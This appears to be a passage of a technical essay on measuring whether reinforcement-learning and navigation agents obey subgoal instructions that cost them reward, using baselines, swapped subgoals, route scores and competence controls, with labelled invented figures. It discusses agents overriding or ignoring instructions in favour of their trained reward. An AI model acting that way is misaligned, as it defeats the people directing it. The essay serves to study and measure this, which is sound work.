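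The follow-up solved this by generating return journeys. A second network estimates which action would undo each step, and the program uses these estimates to reverse every recorded route. When Lee trained a single network on the final goal and on subgoals in both directions, the agent reached neither the final goal nor the subgoals, and in some tests it walked straight off the grid. This wasn't an override, because the agent missed the final goal too. With a network dedicated to subgoals, the agent completed round trips and passed through all the subgoals in 20 further scenarios. It took 338 steps on average when Lee penalised roundabout routes in training, and 411 when he didn't.

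Those 20 successes are weak evidence of how the agent handles conflict, because the reward for the final goal mostly trained a different network. The dedicated network learned to reach whatever point it received as a subgoal, and in the tests it received the target as one more point on the list. While C was the active subgoal, its goal input would not include G. The penalty for roundabout routes also compares the agent's steps with the shortest way to the current subgoal, so a subgoal far from the target adds no penalty if the agent goes straight there. Like the feudal worker, the agent should therefore go to C however much reward it loses at G. The program settles the conflict in advance by putting the subgoal network in charge, so a real test of conflict would need one network trained on both rewards, or a learned rule for switching between the two networks.

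Lee's world of keys and doors is a partial exception. Picking up a key earned a reward of 10, and he reports that the dedicated network sometimes became "confused" when a key was nearby, though he doesn't count how often. He attributes this to the agent being able to earn more by going to the key than by reaching its subgoal, and concludes that the agent was only partly controllable there. This is the closest either paper comes to showing a reward outweigh a subgoal. But the key was also on the agent's list, after the two subgoals Lee had chosen, so the agent may have visited the right places in the wrong order.

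The earlier paper doesn't report how often the agent passed through its subgoals. Both papers show routes that agents took without subgoals, but neither counts how often those routes crossed the cells that Lee later named as subgoals. On trips that averaged more than 330 steps, an agent could cross some of those cells by accident.

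## Telling obedience from the agent's usual route

A test that counts every visit to a subgoal as obedience, as Lee's tests do, includes visits the agent would have made anyway. This is the *default-path confound*. The remedy is to run the agent twice from each start, once with the subgoal and once without, and subtract the visit rate without the subgoal from the rate with it.

*CAST* (2025), which describes a way to teach robots to follow instructions, points out that if an instruction adds nothing to what the robot already observes, the model may ignore it and still reach high training accuracy. On the example grid, an agent whose training subgoals all lay along its usual route could ignore them all without losing any return.

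### Mapping the usual route

The experimenter first runs the agent without a subgoal, using the same starting points and random seeds as the later test. A seed determines a program's "random" choices, so reusing it reproduces them. The experimenter then records each cell's *baseline rate*, the share of runs in which the agent enters that cell.

If the agent always takes its most probable action and always starts at (0,0), every run on this grid is identical. To get different runs, the experimenter has to vary the starting position or sample the agent's actions from its policy's probabilities.

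The map also helps in choosing subgoals, since an instruction can make the most difference for cells that the agent rarely enters. Some of those cells will have had few visits by chance, so baseline rates from the same runs will tend to be too low. The baseline rates should come from a fresh batch of runs instead.

A random walk is a poor baseline for what an agent would do without instructions. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained navigation models with some of their inputs replaced by zeros. In one task, the agent had to approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave in response to a written question. In familiar rooms, the full model succeeded 77.7% of the time, a model that saw the room but never the question 35.6%, and an agent taking random steps 2.2%. Comparing the full model only with random steps would therefore overstate the question's effect. Thomason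 and colleagues recommend removing each kind of input in turn and reporting all the results.

Their comparison measures how much of the task a model can learn to do without the question. A subgoal test needs to measure what this particular agent does when nobody names a subgoal, so the experimenter should remove the subgoal from the trained agent's input instead of training another agent.

### Subtracting the baseline

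The second step is to repeat the runs with the subgoal named, keeping everything else the same, including the rule for what counts as a visit. The third is to report the *lift*, which is the rate of visits when the experimenter names the cell minus the baseline rate. The invented figures below cover 100 pairs of runs for each subgoal. A pair is "gained" if the agent entered the cell only when the experimenter named it, and "lost" if the agent entered only when the experimenter didn't.

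| Subgoal | Visits when named | Visits when not named | Gained / lost | Lift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the default path | 98 | 97 | 3 / 2 | 1 (−3 to 5) |
| B, off it at no cost | 80 | 3 | 78 / 1 | 77 (68 to 86) |
| C, off it and costly | 20 | 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 (12 to 28) |

The plain success rate averages 66%, and the lift averages 33 points. Neither average describes how the agent handles a conflict, because only C costs it reward. The lift for C is 20 points. The plain average also depends on the choice of subgoals. Adding a second subgoal just like A would raise it to 74% without any change in the agent.

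The interval comes from the pairs. With $b$ runs gained and $c$ lost out of $n$ pairs, the lift is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Pairing helps most with cells that the agent crosses about half the time. Suppose the agent enters the middle cell, (2,2), in 60 runs when the experimenter names it and 51 when not, with 12 pairs where it enters only when the cell is named and 3 where it enters only when it isn't. The paired interval for this 9-point lift is 2 to 16 points. Treating the two batches as unrelated would widen it to −5 to 23, which includes zero, so the experimenter couldn't distinguish the lift from no effect.

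The formula is unreliable when almost nothing changes between the two batches. If the agent reaches the subgoal in 0 of 100 baseline runs, its true baseline rate could still be almost 4% by the Wilson interval, a standard method for rates near zero.

The closest published version of this procedure tests simulated robot arms that act on camera images and written instructions. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran each condition from the same 200 starting states with the same seeds and changed only the instruction. When they gave one model the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, it completed that task in 92.0% of runs. With an empty instruction, it completed the same task in 3.0%, so the lift from the instruction was 89 points. In 179 of the 200 pairs, the model completed the task only with the instruction, and in 1 pair it did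 so only without it. Jang and colleagues assess such splits with McNemar's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both conditions had the same effect.

Their intervals take into account that starting states built for the same task tend to produce similar behaviour, so 200 runs provide less information than 200 independent runs would. They also found that the outcome from a single starting state often changed with the seed, which is a reason to run several seeds from each one.

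These robots learned by imitating demonstrations, so they had no training reward that the instruction could reduce. No published test appears to subtract a baseline in this way for subgoals that lower the return an agent was trained on.

### Why the room for improvement is a bad divisor

The largest lift A could have had is 3 points, because the agent already went there in 97 runs. It is tempting to correct for this by dividing each lift by the room left above the baseline:

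$$\frac{\text{rate when named} - \text{baseline rate}}{1 - \text{baseline rate}}$$

This gives 79% for B, 20% for C and 33% for A, which makes the agent look more obedient about A than about C. But A's figure depends on a single run. One more visit to A when the experimenter named it would have raised the figure to 67%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0. Dividing A's interval in the same way gives a range of about −110% to 180%, even before allowing for error in the baseline. The formula also divides by zero when the baseline is 100%.

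The runs with A contain almost no information about obedience, and rescaling can't add any. It is better to report the lift in percentage points beside the baseline, and to decide before the test that cells above some baseline rate won't count as evidence for or against obedience.

### What to give the agent in place of a subgoal

"Without a subgoal" can mean several things, and each gives a somewhat different baseline.

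| Input in the comparison run | What it holds fixed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Layout, start and seed | The network may never have met a blank |
| A random subgoal | The same, plus a familiar kind of input | The other subgoal may lead through the tested cell |
| A subgoal from another episode | The same, plus how often each subgoal occurs | It may not suit this start or layout |
| The final goal | A familiar kind of input and the destination | It may make the agent head for G more directly than usual |

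A blank subgoal, which seems the natural choice, must still be encoded as specific numbers. If the example agent receives its subgoal as coordinates, an input of all zeros means (0,0), the cell where it starts. Software can also replace a blank. Jang and colleagues note that one robot package turns an empty instruction into "Perform the task." Experimenters should therefore report the exact input the network received.

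Small differences between uninformative inputs can greatly change an agent's behaviour. SmolVLA, one of the models Jang and colleagues tested, moved without touching anything in 0.5% of runs when the instruction was empty and in 76.5% when it was "do something". An unfamiliar input may also disrupt the agent altogether. *DeRail* (2026) describes a robot whose gripper kept moving to the right, with no recognisable purpose, when the experimenters intervened on its vision. Comparing against a disrupted agent is misleading because the agent may fail to reach cells it would normally cross, which would make the lift too high.

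Including blank subgoals in training avoids this. Waypoints are optional in *Control-ITRA* (2025), a system for steering simulated drivers, so having none is an ordinary situation for its drivers. They are then expected to fall back on the human-like habits they have learned.

A random subgoal keeps the input familiar, but the agent may cross the tested cell on its way to another cell. Suppose the experimenter is testing B and uses C as the subgoal in the comparison runs. The only shortest route from the start to C runs straight up column 0 through B, so a perfectly obedient agent that takes the shortest route would enter B every time in both conditions, and its lift for B would be zero. The experimenter therefore has to exclude any comparison subgoal whose natural route passes through the tested cell.

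Taking subgoals from other episodes keeps the overall mix of subgoals the same, so a difference between runs can't be due merely to rarer subgoals in the comparison runs. But a borrowed subgoal may not fit its new episode. It might be inside a wall or, if training subgoals were always within a few steps of the start, farther away than any the agent has practised reaching. Borrowing only between episodes with the same start and layout avoids most of these problems.

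Naming the final goal, G, suits agents that always need a goal as input. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) train an agent partly by sending it to places it has already visited, then give it the final goal through the same input. But naming G also instructs the agent to go there, so an agent that wanders when its input is blank may walk straight to G instead, which lowers the baseline for the cells it would have wandered through.

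When an agent follows written directions, testers can remove most of the route description, keep the destination, and compare the agent's behavior with and without the missing text. In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) gave agents in simulated houses only the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each instruction. An agent they had rewarded for reaching the destination followed the described route no better with the full text than with those five tokens.

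No single comparison input is right for every agent, so two are worth running. If the lift for C is about 20 points whether the comparison input is a blank or the final goal, the choice matters little. If the lift is 20 points with one and 2 with the other, it depends heavily on the comparison input and is weak evidence about obedience.

### Matched and swapped subgoals

Even a large lift may not be due to obedience, because naming a subgoal might make the agent stray from its usual route and enter many cells more often. To check for this, the experimenter can also count visits to an unnamed cell that is just as far away. For C, a good match is (6,0), the opposite corner. Each is six steps from the start and six from G, so a visit to either reduces the return by 34%. If naming C produces 20 visits to C and 18 to (6,0), with a baseline of 0 for both, the lift comes more from straying than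 from obedience.

Subgoals at the same distance can differ in difficulty. The corner at (6,0) is two cells past A, in the direction the agent usually sets off, whereas C is in a part of the grid that it seldom enters. If the agent went to (6,0) in 70 runs when told to and to C in only 20, the loss of reward couldn't explain the gap, because it is the same for both. Habit or lack of practice could explain it, and a competence control would help to separate these two explanations.

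The experimenter can also swap the two matched cells, naming C in half of the runs from a given start and (6,0) in the other half. Both conditions then use an ordinary instruction and differ only in its content, so the test doesn't need a blank. An agent that follows instructions goes to each cell more often when that cell is named. An agent that merely prefers one of the corners goes there whichever cell is named.

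The swap has to change what the agent needs to do. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) separates changes to a robot's input that alter the action needed for success from those that don't, because robots that cope well with new wording can still fail to choose a different action. Replacing A with (2,0) on the example grid doesn't change what the agent needs to do, since its usual route crosses both.

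Robotics researchers widely use swapped instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) assigns different feasible tasks to the same arrangement of objects. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) also try arbitrary nouns and unrelated sentences, because a robot can succeed by inferring the task from the scene without following its instruction. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction to name another object in view, and their robot reached the new target in 72% of scenes, compared with 74% for the original.

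The results depend heavily on whether the scene alone identifies the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a swap test of OpenVLA-OFT, a robot model, on two sets of tasks. In the first, a single scene allowed ten tasks, so only the instruction could identify the right one, and the robot followed 97% of swapped instructions. In the second, each task had its own arrangement of objects, and the robot followed at most 1% of swapped instructions and carried out the scene's usual task in at least 97% of runs. It also completed the usual task in 97% to 100% of runs when the instruction was gibberish, so a high success rate with matching instructions would not have shown obedience, as in cell A.

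A second model, $\pi_{0.5}$, completed the swapped task in 28% of runs in those same scenes, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. More than half of its failures to follow the instruction were therefore not returns to habit. Swap tests should record whether the agent reached the named destination, the usual one, or neither.

### Scoring the route, the order and the timing

A single visit is a crude measure when the instruction describes a whole route. Jain and colleagues score how closely an agent's route $P$ matches a reference route $R$. They first calculate coverage, which is high when every point $r$ on the reference route has some point of the agent's route nearby:

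$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} e^{-d(r,P)/d_{th}}$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of points on the reference route, $d(r,P)$ is the distance from $r$ to the nearest point on the agent's route, and $d_{th}$ sets how quickly credit falls with distance. The final score is the coverage times a length score, so an agent can't gain credit by wandering everywhere. The length score is $L / (L + |L - \text{length of } P|)$, where $L$ is the coverage times the length of the reference route.

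Suppose the reference route on the example grid goes up to C, right along the top row and down to G. An agent that follows it exactly scores 1. The default path, which stays far from C, still scores 0.09 if $d_{th}$ is one step and 0.35 if it is three. A route score therefore needs a baseline, just as a count of visits does.

The baseline is likely to be high where the described routes are predictable. Zhou, Liu and Mu (2021), in *Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, point out that in Room-to-Room, a collection of routes through houses, the start and destination nearly always determine the whole route, because every route is a shortest path. Jain and colleagues joined pairs of these routes into longer, winding ones, but Zhou and colleagues could still split those into about 0.21 shortest paths per step, compared with 0.79 for routes chosen at random. An agent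 that worked out a few turning points could fill in the rest by taking shortest paths.

Route scores also suit instructions that describe a whole route better than those that only name places to visit. Jain and colleagues wanted a perfect score to require an exact match. But if the instruction is only to visit C first, an agent that goes up to C, back down to row 4 and then right to G has obeyed it just as well as one that follows the reference route, and also takes the minimum of 12 steps. With $d_{th}$ at one step, it scores 0.49. For an instruction that names places, it is fairer to check that the agent reached them in the right order.

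The experimenter can also swap the order of the subgoals. "A, then B, then G" and "B, then A, then G" involve the same cells and both take at least 16 steps, so the minimum loss of reward is the same. An agent that visits both cells in its usual order, whatever the instruction, would get a perfect score if the test only counted visits, but it would fail one of the two instructions.

Timing helps distinguish a deliberate trip from an accidental one. An efficient agent told to visit C arrives on the sixth step, whereas one that wanders might arrive on the fortieth. The experimenter can set a deadline of six steps plus the number the agent usually wastes, and count only visits before it.

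The deadline should be the same in both conditions, because an agent with more time has more chances to reach a cell by accident. Zhao and colleagues warn against directly comparing their robot's lifting rates with and without a valid target, because runs with a valid target could end as soon as the robot lifted the named object, while the others continued to the time limit. On the example grid, the runs with a subgoal may be the longer ones. A run without a subgoal usually ends at G after eight steps, but an agent that has left its usual route may still be moving then and may reach the named cell by accident.

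## Route instructions against a goal reward in house navigation

Room-to-Room is a 2018 collection of written directions for routes through photographed buildings. An agent stands at one of a set of fixed positions, sees the view in all directions, and either moves to a neighbouring position or stops. It succeeds if it stops close enough to the destination, usually within 3 metres. Each route has three sets of directions and is the shortest path to a destination at least 5 metres away, so following the directions never takes the agent out of its way or loses it any reward. Every route therefore has the default-path confound, because an agent that understood only the end of the directions and took the shortest path there would look as obedient as one that followed every step.

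Jain and colleagues removed this overlap by joining pairs of routes where one finished near the start of the other. They linked the two routes by the shortest connecting path and combined the two sets of directions in order. In houses that the agents had not trained in, routes in the new collection, called Room-for-Room, average 20.2 metres, while the direct route from start to destination averages 10.1 metres.

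Success weighted by path length (SPL), a score already in use, is no help on such routes. It is 0 for a failure, and for a success it is the shortest distance divided by the distance walked. In Jain and colleagues' example, an agent that goes straight to the destination gets a perfect 1.0, while one that keeps close to the described route gets 0.17. They proposed Coverage weighted by Length Score (CLS) instead, the product of coverage and length score described in the previous section. On CLS, the direct agent gets 0.23 and the other gets 0.87.

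If the agent walks farther than its coverage, PC, times the length of the described route, CLS equals $\text{PC}^2 \times \text{PL}(R)/\text{PL}(P)$, where $\text{PL}(R)$ and $\text{PL}(P)$ are the lengths of the described route and the agent's own. Doubling the distance walked at the same coverage then halves the score.

### One network design, two rewards

Jain and colleagues trained an existing design, Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching, with two different rewards. Under the goal-oriented reward, the agent received at each step a reward equal to how much closer it had moved to the destination, and 1 at the end if it stopped close enough. Under the fidelity-oriented reward, it received nothing until the end, and then 1 for success plus the CLS of its whole walk. Both agents started by imitating the reference routes and gradually shifted to training on reward.

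On Room-to-Room, the choice of reward made little difference. In unseen houses, the goal-rewarded agent succeeded in 41.1% of runs and the fidelity-rewarded agent in 40.8%, and their CLS was 47.4 and 50.9 out of 100, respectively. Cutting the directions to their last five tokens brought both down to about 35.

On Room-for-Room the two came apart. The table gives CLS when the agents had all of the directions, the last five tokens, or nothing.

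| Agent and houses | Full directions | Last five tokens | No directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, unseen houses | 20.4 | 20.4 | 17.4 |
| Fidelity reward, unseen houses | 34.6 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| Goal reward, familiar houses | 40.4 | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| Fidelity reward, familiar houses | 55.3 | 39.3 | 37.2 |

In unseen houses, giving the agents full directions instead of only the last five tokens raised the fidelity-rewarded agent's score by 9.3 points but did not raise the goal-rewarded agent's. A random walk scored 22.3 there, higher than the goal-rewarded agent with full directions. Jain and colleagues also tried directions from other routes and report results similar to those with no directions.

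The goal-rewarded agent made some use of its directions. In unseen houses, its success rate fell from 28.6% to 23.4% when it was given only the last five tokens of the directions, so the earlier text helped it find the destination, even though it kept no closer to the route. In familiar houses, having directions raised its CLS by 7.1 points. But even without them it scored 10 points more than a random walk, probably because it had learned the houses' layouts.

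Only part of the fidelity-rewarded agent's advantage comes from reading the directions. In unseen houses, it led by 14.2 points with full directions and by 5.6 points, more than a third of that gap, with none. It probably kept this lead because it wandered less, covering 22.8 metres without directions while the other agent covered 34.0.

The 45,162 tests in unseen houses may also make these figures look more exact than they are. The tests recombine 2,249 shorter examples, so many share a stretch of route. There is also only one result for each reward.

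### What a detour costs under each reward

How far these directions conflict with the goal-oriented reward depends on discounting. Write $d_t$ for the distance to the destination after $t$ moves. Over a walk of $T$ moves, the step rewards add up to

$$(d_0 - d_1) + (d_1 - d_2) + \dots + (d_{T-1} - d_T) = d_0 - d_T$$

All the intermediate distances cancel. If the agent walks away from the destination, it loses reward, but it regains the same amount when it walks back. Without discounting, every walk that ends at the destination earns the same total reward, so the agent loses no reward overall by taking the detour.

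Suppose the destination is five 2-metre moves ahead, but the directions first send the agent three moves the other way. The direct route takes five moves and the described route takes eleven, a ratio close to the average in Room-for-Room. Without discounting, both routes earn 11 (10 for the distance and 1 for success). With a discount factor of 0.99, the described route earns 7% less than the direct one. With 0.95, it earns 35% less, about the same relative loss as a visit to C on the example grid. Jain and colleagues include a discount factor in their method but don't give its value, so the size of the conflict isn't known.

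Unlike the agent in the drawing, the goal-rewarded agent that Jain and colleagues trained did not go straight to the destination. In unseen houses it walked 32.5 metres on average, more than three times the direct distance and 12 metres more than the route in the directions. Dividing its SPL by its success rate shows that, in successful runs, the shortest distance averaged only 36% of the distance walked. Its low CLS therefore reflects wandering as well as any shortcuts.

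The fidelity-rewarded agent may have faced no conflict between its instructions and its reward. In the same example, if the direct route's CLS is the 0.23 from the drawing, going direct earns 1.23 when the agent stops, and following the directions exactly earns 2, six actions later. Following the directions gives the higher return at any discount factor above about 0.92. This agent earned reward for doing what the test measures, so its better score shows that training can teach route-following, but not that the agent would follow a route at the expense of its reward.

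### Short cuts in a later replication

In *BabyWalk*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained both kinds of agent again, but their goal-rewarded agent behaved very differently, walking only 12.3 metres on average on Room-for-Room. They also built longer tests by joining three or four Room-to-Room routes, and agents trained on these with the goal reward walked 11.8 and 12.4 metres. They explain that such agents often take short cuts straight to the goal.

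The goal-rewarded agents' successful runs fit that explanation. In those runs, the shortest distance averaged 77% to 81% of the distance walked, compared with 29% to 47% for the fidelity-rewarded agents. But an agent that always walked about 12 metres in a fairly straight line, regardless of the destination, would also succeed mainly when the destination was about that far away. This possibility matters because the goal-rewarded agents failed in more than 70% of runs. Plotting the distance walked against the shortest distance for each route would help to test it.

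In this replication, the gap in CLS on Room-for-Room shrank from 14.2 points to 2.9. The formula for CLS suggests an explanation other than the reward hardly mattering. Treating every run as average gives a rough estimate of coverage from CLS and distance walked.

| Agent, Room-for-Room, unseen houses | Distance walked | CLS | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, goal reward | 32.5 m | 20.4 | 57% |
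| Jain and colleagues, fidelity reward | 28.5 m | 34.6 | 70% |
| Zhu and colleagues, goal reward | 12.3 m | 36.3 | 47% |
| Zhu and colleagues, fidelity reward | 26.4 m | 39.2 | 72% |

By these estimates, the agent that took short cuts covered less of the described route than the one that wandered, but its CLS was 16 points higher because it walked much less. The difference in coverage between the two rewards was larger in the replication than in the original. The estimates come from averages and could be off by several points, but they show why CLS should be reported with the distance walked.

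The same caution applies to Zhu and colleagues' own agent, which splits the directions into short steps and carries them out one at a time. After imitation learning alone, it had a CLS of 27.9 and walked 43.4 metres. Training with the fidelity reward raised its CLS to 45.5 and shortened the walk to 22.8 metres, but its success rate barely changed. The shorter walk could by itself explain the whole improvement in CLS.

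Coverage also takes no account of order. Many later studies therefore use normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which pairs up the points of the two routes in sequence and adds the distances between the pairs to give a total, DTW. *Data-Centric Recursive Self-Improvement for Navigation via Policy-Synchronized Language-Action Dual Bootstrapping* (2026) gives the score for one route as

$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(P,R)}{M\delta}\right)$$

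where $M$ is the number of points on the reference route and $\delta$ is 3 metres. On this measure, Zhu and colleagues' goal-rewarded and fidelity-rewarded agents tied at 31.3 on Room-for-Room. So the reward made a large difference to how far the agents walked, and whether it made them more faithful to the route depends on the score.

### Agents of 2025 and 2026

Current agents mostly move through continuous space in small turns and forward steps, but many tests still use the old routes. *ETP-R1* (2025) notes that the reference paths in the continuous version of Room-to-Room are always the shortest routes to the goal, averaging 9.89 metres. Those in Room-Across-Room, a newer collection with much longer instructions, average 15.23 metres and often aren't the shortest.

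High route scores on Room-to-Room are weak evidence of obedience, because its routes are the shortest ones and an agent that aimed only for the destination would score well too. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) reports a median nDTW of 90% to 91% among the successful runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on these routes. About 9% of the successful runs scored below 50%, including one in which the model doubled back to a kitchen before finishing less than a metre from the goal.

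Scores on Room-for-Room itself have risen considerably. *3D Gaussian Map with Open-Set Semantic Grouping for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) reports a success rate of 47% in unseen houses, with a CLS of 60 and an nDTW of 52. Jain and colleagues' best success rate there was 28.6%, and their best CLS was 34.6. Better vision and exploration could raise all of these scores, though, so only a matching run without the route description would show how much of the gain comes from following directions.

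Designers don't always want more route-following. When *ActiveVLN* (2025) added an nDTW term to a reward for success on Room-to-Room, overall performance fell, although one mixture of the two rewards brought the agent closest to the destination on average. In *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (2026), the robot receives a reference path as an input, earns nothing for staying on it, and gets a bonus for bypassing unnecessary detours. The path may be noisy or inefficient, so leaving it is often right, and a robot that leaves an inconvenient path is doing what its designers rewarded.

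The most direct recent evidence comes from *NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which tested four navigation models on pairs of routes from Room-to-Room and Room-Across-Room that share a stretch and then divide. At the fork, the model has the same view, history and directions for the part already walked, whichever branch it is to take. Only the remaining directions differ. Sun and colleagues kept 3,252 cases in which the correct next four actions differ between the branches, so a model that followed its directions perfectly would never produce the same four actions for both.

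| Model | Success on Room-Across-Room | Same actions for both branches | Directions favour the right actions on both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56% | 86% | 29% |
| StreamVLN | 54% | 32% | 80% |
| JanusVLN | 51% | 31% | 73% |
| FutureNav | 55% | 25% | 71% |

The last column gives the percentage of cases in which each branch's correct actions became more probable when the model had that branch's directions. Chance alone would give about 25%. Uni-NaVid has the highest success rate of the four models but barely responds when the directions change. Matching directions made its correct actions 1.3% more probable on average, compared with 2.3 times as probable for StreamVLN. FutureNav changed its actions most often, but they shifted less towards the correct ones, so counting changes alone would have ranked it too high.

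Most of these forks come from training routes, so a model that remembers those routes could score higher than it otherwise would. StreamVLN assigned higher probability to the correct actions with the original directions than when Sun and colleagues had spliced in the ending from another route, and the difference was larger on training routes. The test also stops after four actions. Each branch is correct for its own directions, so the directions don't conflict with a reward and the fork tests responsiveness, as cell B does on the example grid.

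Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, also tested current systems with only the end of the directions, using 174 Room-to-Room routes. AwareVLN, a model trained for navigation, dropped from 62% success to 35%, and its nDTW fell from 65 to 48. Their own system, which combines general-purpose models without any navigation training, also succeeded less often, but its nDTW rose from 35 to 39. The rise came from wandering less, with an average walk of 11 metres instead of 19, since the system can't have followed the route better after losing the description of it.

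They also swapped "left" and "right" in the instruction for the first turn of 82 routes. AwareVLN, by far the best of the three systems at reaching destinations, turned in the new direction in 44% of runs with the swapped word and 7% with the original, an increase of 37 percentage points. With the swapped word, it still turned in the original direction in 55% of runs. The increase was 57 points for their own system (71% against 13%) and zero for CA-Nav, which uses a language model only to split the directions into subgoals.

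Reversing the first turn comes closer to a conflict between the instruction and the goal, because a wrong first turn can make the agent miss the destination. With the word reversed, AwareVLN reached the original goal 46% of the time, down from 65%. But Peng and colleagues checked only that the agent had room to move in the new direction, not that it could reach the goal that way. The rest of the directions still described the old route, so an agent that disobeyed the reversed word and turned the original way may have been following all the other words.

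## Telling refusal from inability

When an agent skips a subgoal that would reduce its reward, the agent may have been unable to reach it. This is hard to rule out because these subgoals lie away from the shortest routes, where a well-trained agent has had the least practice. As training goes on, the agent spends more of its time on high-reward routes.

### How agents do off their own path

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) divide states into three kinds: those an agent reaches by following its own policy, those it could reach only by acting differently, and those it could not reach at all. They tested an agent on a version of Amidar, a video game that rewards the player for each segment of a grid it crosses for the first time. When they marked one segment as already crossed before the game began, the agent had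 slightly less left to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured a similar weakness in simulated walking robots. They let one trained agent control the robot for part of a successful run, then handed control to another. On a humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, fell over in 3.9% of ordinary runs and 81.6% of runs where they took over from other PPO agents. On a four-legged robot, which is easier to balance, the figures were 1.0% and 3.5%.

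These agents had no subgoal, so the falls can't have been refusals. Each agent tended to hold the robot in its own posture, and after a handover it had to get back to that posture from the other agent's. The two robots also differed, so an experimenter has to measure whether an agent is competent off its usual path rather than assume that it is or isn't.

The agent's value estimates can warn of inability. Some agents in this experiment had learned to estimate the return that would follow an action. For the humanoid, when the previous controller came from the same training method, the estimate averaged 103 in states that led to a fall and 305 in states from which the agent recovered. The two sets of estimates overlapped a good deal, so a low value is a reason to run a competence control but can't replace one.

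Experimenters who train their own agent can avoid much of the problem. Lan and colleagues started some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in its training. In most settings, this cut the failure rate after a handover by more than two thirds. On a grid of 49 cells, experimenters could easily start training episodes in every cell.

### Competence controls and what they miss

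The simplest control is to make C the final goal by moving the reward and its marker there and giving no subgoal. (Researchers did something similar with a maze agent by moving the cheese it had learned to find.) If the agent reaches C, it can get there from the start. But it may have done so by heading for the goal's colour, and might still be unable to find C from a subgoal instruction. If it fails, it may be because the goal was never in that corner during training. Langosco and colleagues describe agents with this problem, which kept travelling to the goal's old position.

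Another option is to keep the instruction to visit C and remove G. For a language model, the equivalent is to ask for the step when skipping it would gain nothing. Removing G eliminates the conflict between the instruction and the reward, but it also means the episode no longer ends at (4,4), so the agent has more time to wander into C by accident. The experimenter therefore needs a deadline and a baseline run with neither G nor a subgoal. An agent that has learned a fixed sequence of moves will still walk to (4,4) and fail the control, even if it could have reached C.

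If the agent trained with goals in the same row as (4,6), moving G there, as in the test with graded costs, is less disruptive. The agent then loses no reward by visiting C, but it still has the instruction and a final goal.

The experimenter can also start the agent closer to C. From (0,4), C is two steps away and the detour still adds four steps, so the relative loss remains 34%. The subgoal bonus needed to make the visit worthwhile also remains 0.279. If the agent obeys in 20 runs out of 100 from (0,0) but 80 from (0,4), the rise can't be due to a smaller loss of reward. Starting at (0,5) would be a mistake, because the detour then adds only two steps and the loss falls to 19%. However, a nearby start tests only the last part of the walk, and the relay experiments show that putting an agent in an unfamiliar state can make it fail.

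The experimenter can briefly retrain a copy of the agent, rewarding it for visiting C. If the copy soon goes there reliably, it may have had most of the skill already, or it may have learned the route during the retraining. Giving an untrained network the same number of training episodes helps to separate these explanations. The copy may also have learned to visit C whatever the instruction, so the experimenter should name (6,0) in some of the test runs. Witty and colleagues used extra training to measure the difficulty of a situation rather than the ability of the agent under test. They trained benchmark agents on each altered version of their game to find out how much reward an agent could earn there.

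Finally, the experimenter should start the agent at C and see whether it can reach G. Suppose it succeeds in only half of these runs. Its expected return from going through C is then at most 0.141, half of what a perfect agent would get, so by visiting C it loses at least 67% of the best return instead of 34%. Such an agent might avoid C even if it would have accepted the 34% loss that the experimenter calculated from the map.

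### From results to verdicts

In the invented results from the earlier comparison with the usual route, the agent visited C in 20 of 100 runs when the experimenter named it and in none otherwise. Suppose that, from the same starts and seeds, it reaches C in 90 of 100 runs when C is the final goal. Then inability explains at most 10 of the 80 runs in which it didn't visit C when told to, and at least 70 are overrides.

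Now suppose it reaches C as the final goal in only 25 runs. Then between 5 and 25 of the failures are overrides, and the other 55 to 75 are due to inability. If the 20 obedient runs are all among the 25, the agent obeyed in 80% of the runs in which it could. So the same 20% obedience rate could come from an agent that rarely goes to C when it can or from one that nearly always does. The experimenter can replace these ranges with a count by checking each pair of runs. An agent that acts partly at random may succeed with one seed and fail with the next, so several seeds per start are better than one.

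This calculation accounts only for the agent's ability to walk to C, but the agent also has to recognise which cell the instruction refers to. Its 80 visits to B show that it can do this for at least one cell off its usual route.

The verdict also depends on how well the agent pursues G when it has no subgoal.

| Reaches C when nothing competes | Told to visit C, with G present | Reaches G with no subgoal | Verdict |
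|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually goes to G instead | Usually | Mostly overrides |
| Usually | Usually reaches neither | Usually | Unclear, since the instruction may have disrupted the agent |
| Rarely | Usually goes to G instead | Usually | Mostly inability, with little evidence about conflict |
| Usually | Usually visits C | Usually | Obedience at this cost, if the baseline rate is low |
| Usually | Usually visits C | Rarely | Possibly accidental obedience by an agent with little to lose |
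| Rarely | Usually visits C | Either | The control is probably faulty |
| Rarely | Usually reaches neither | Rarely | An agent too weak for the test |

Obedience can be accidental. Suppose an agent reaches G in only 10 of 100 runs without a subgoal but visits C in 60 when told to. Its average return without the subgoal is at most 0.043, even if it takes a shortest route whenever it succeeds, so it can't lose more than that by visiting C. A perfect agent loses 0.148. This agent appears three times as obedient as the one in the example, but more practice at reaching G might alone make it stop visiting C.

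### Robot arms with new instructions in familiar scenes

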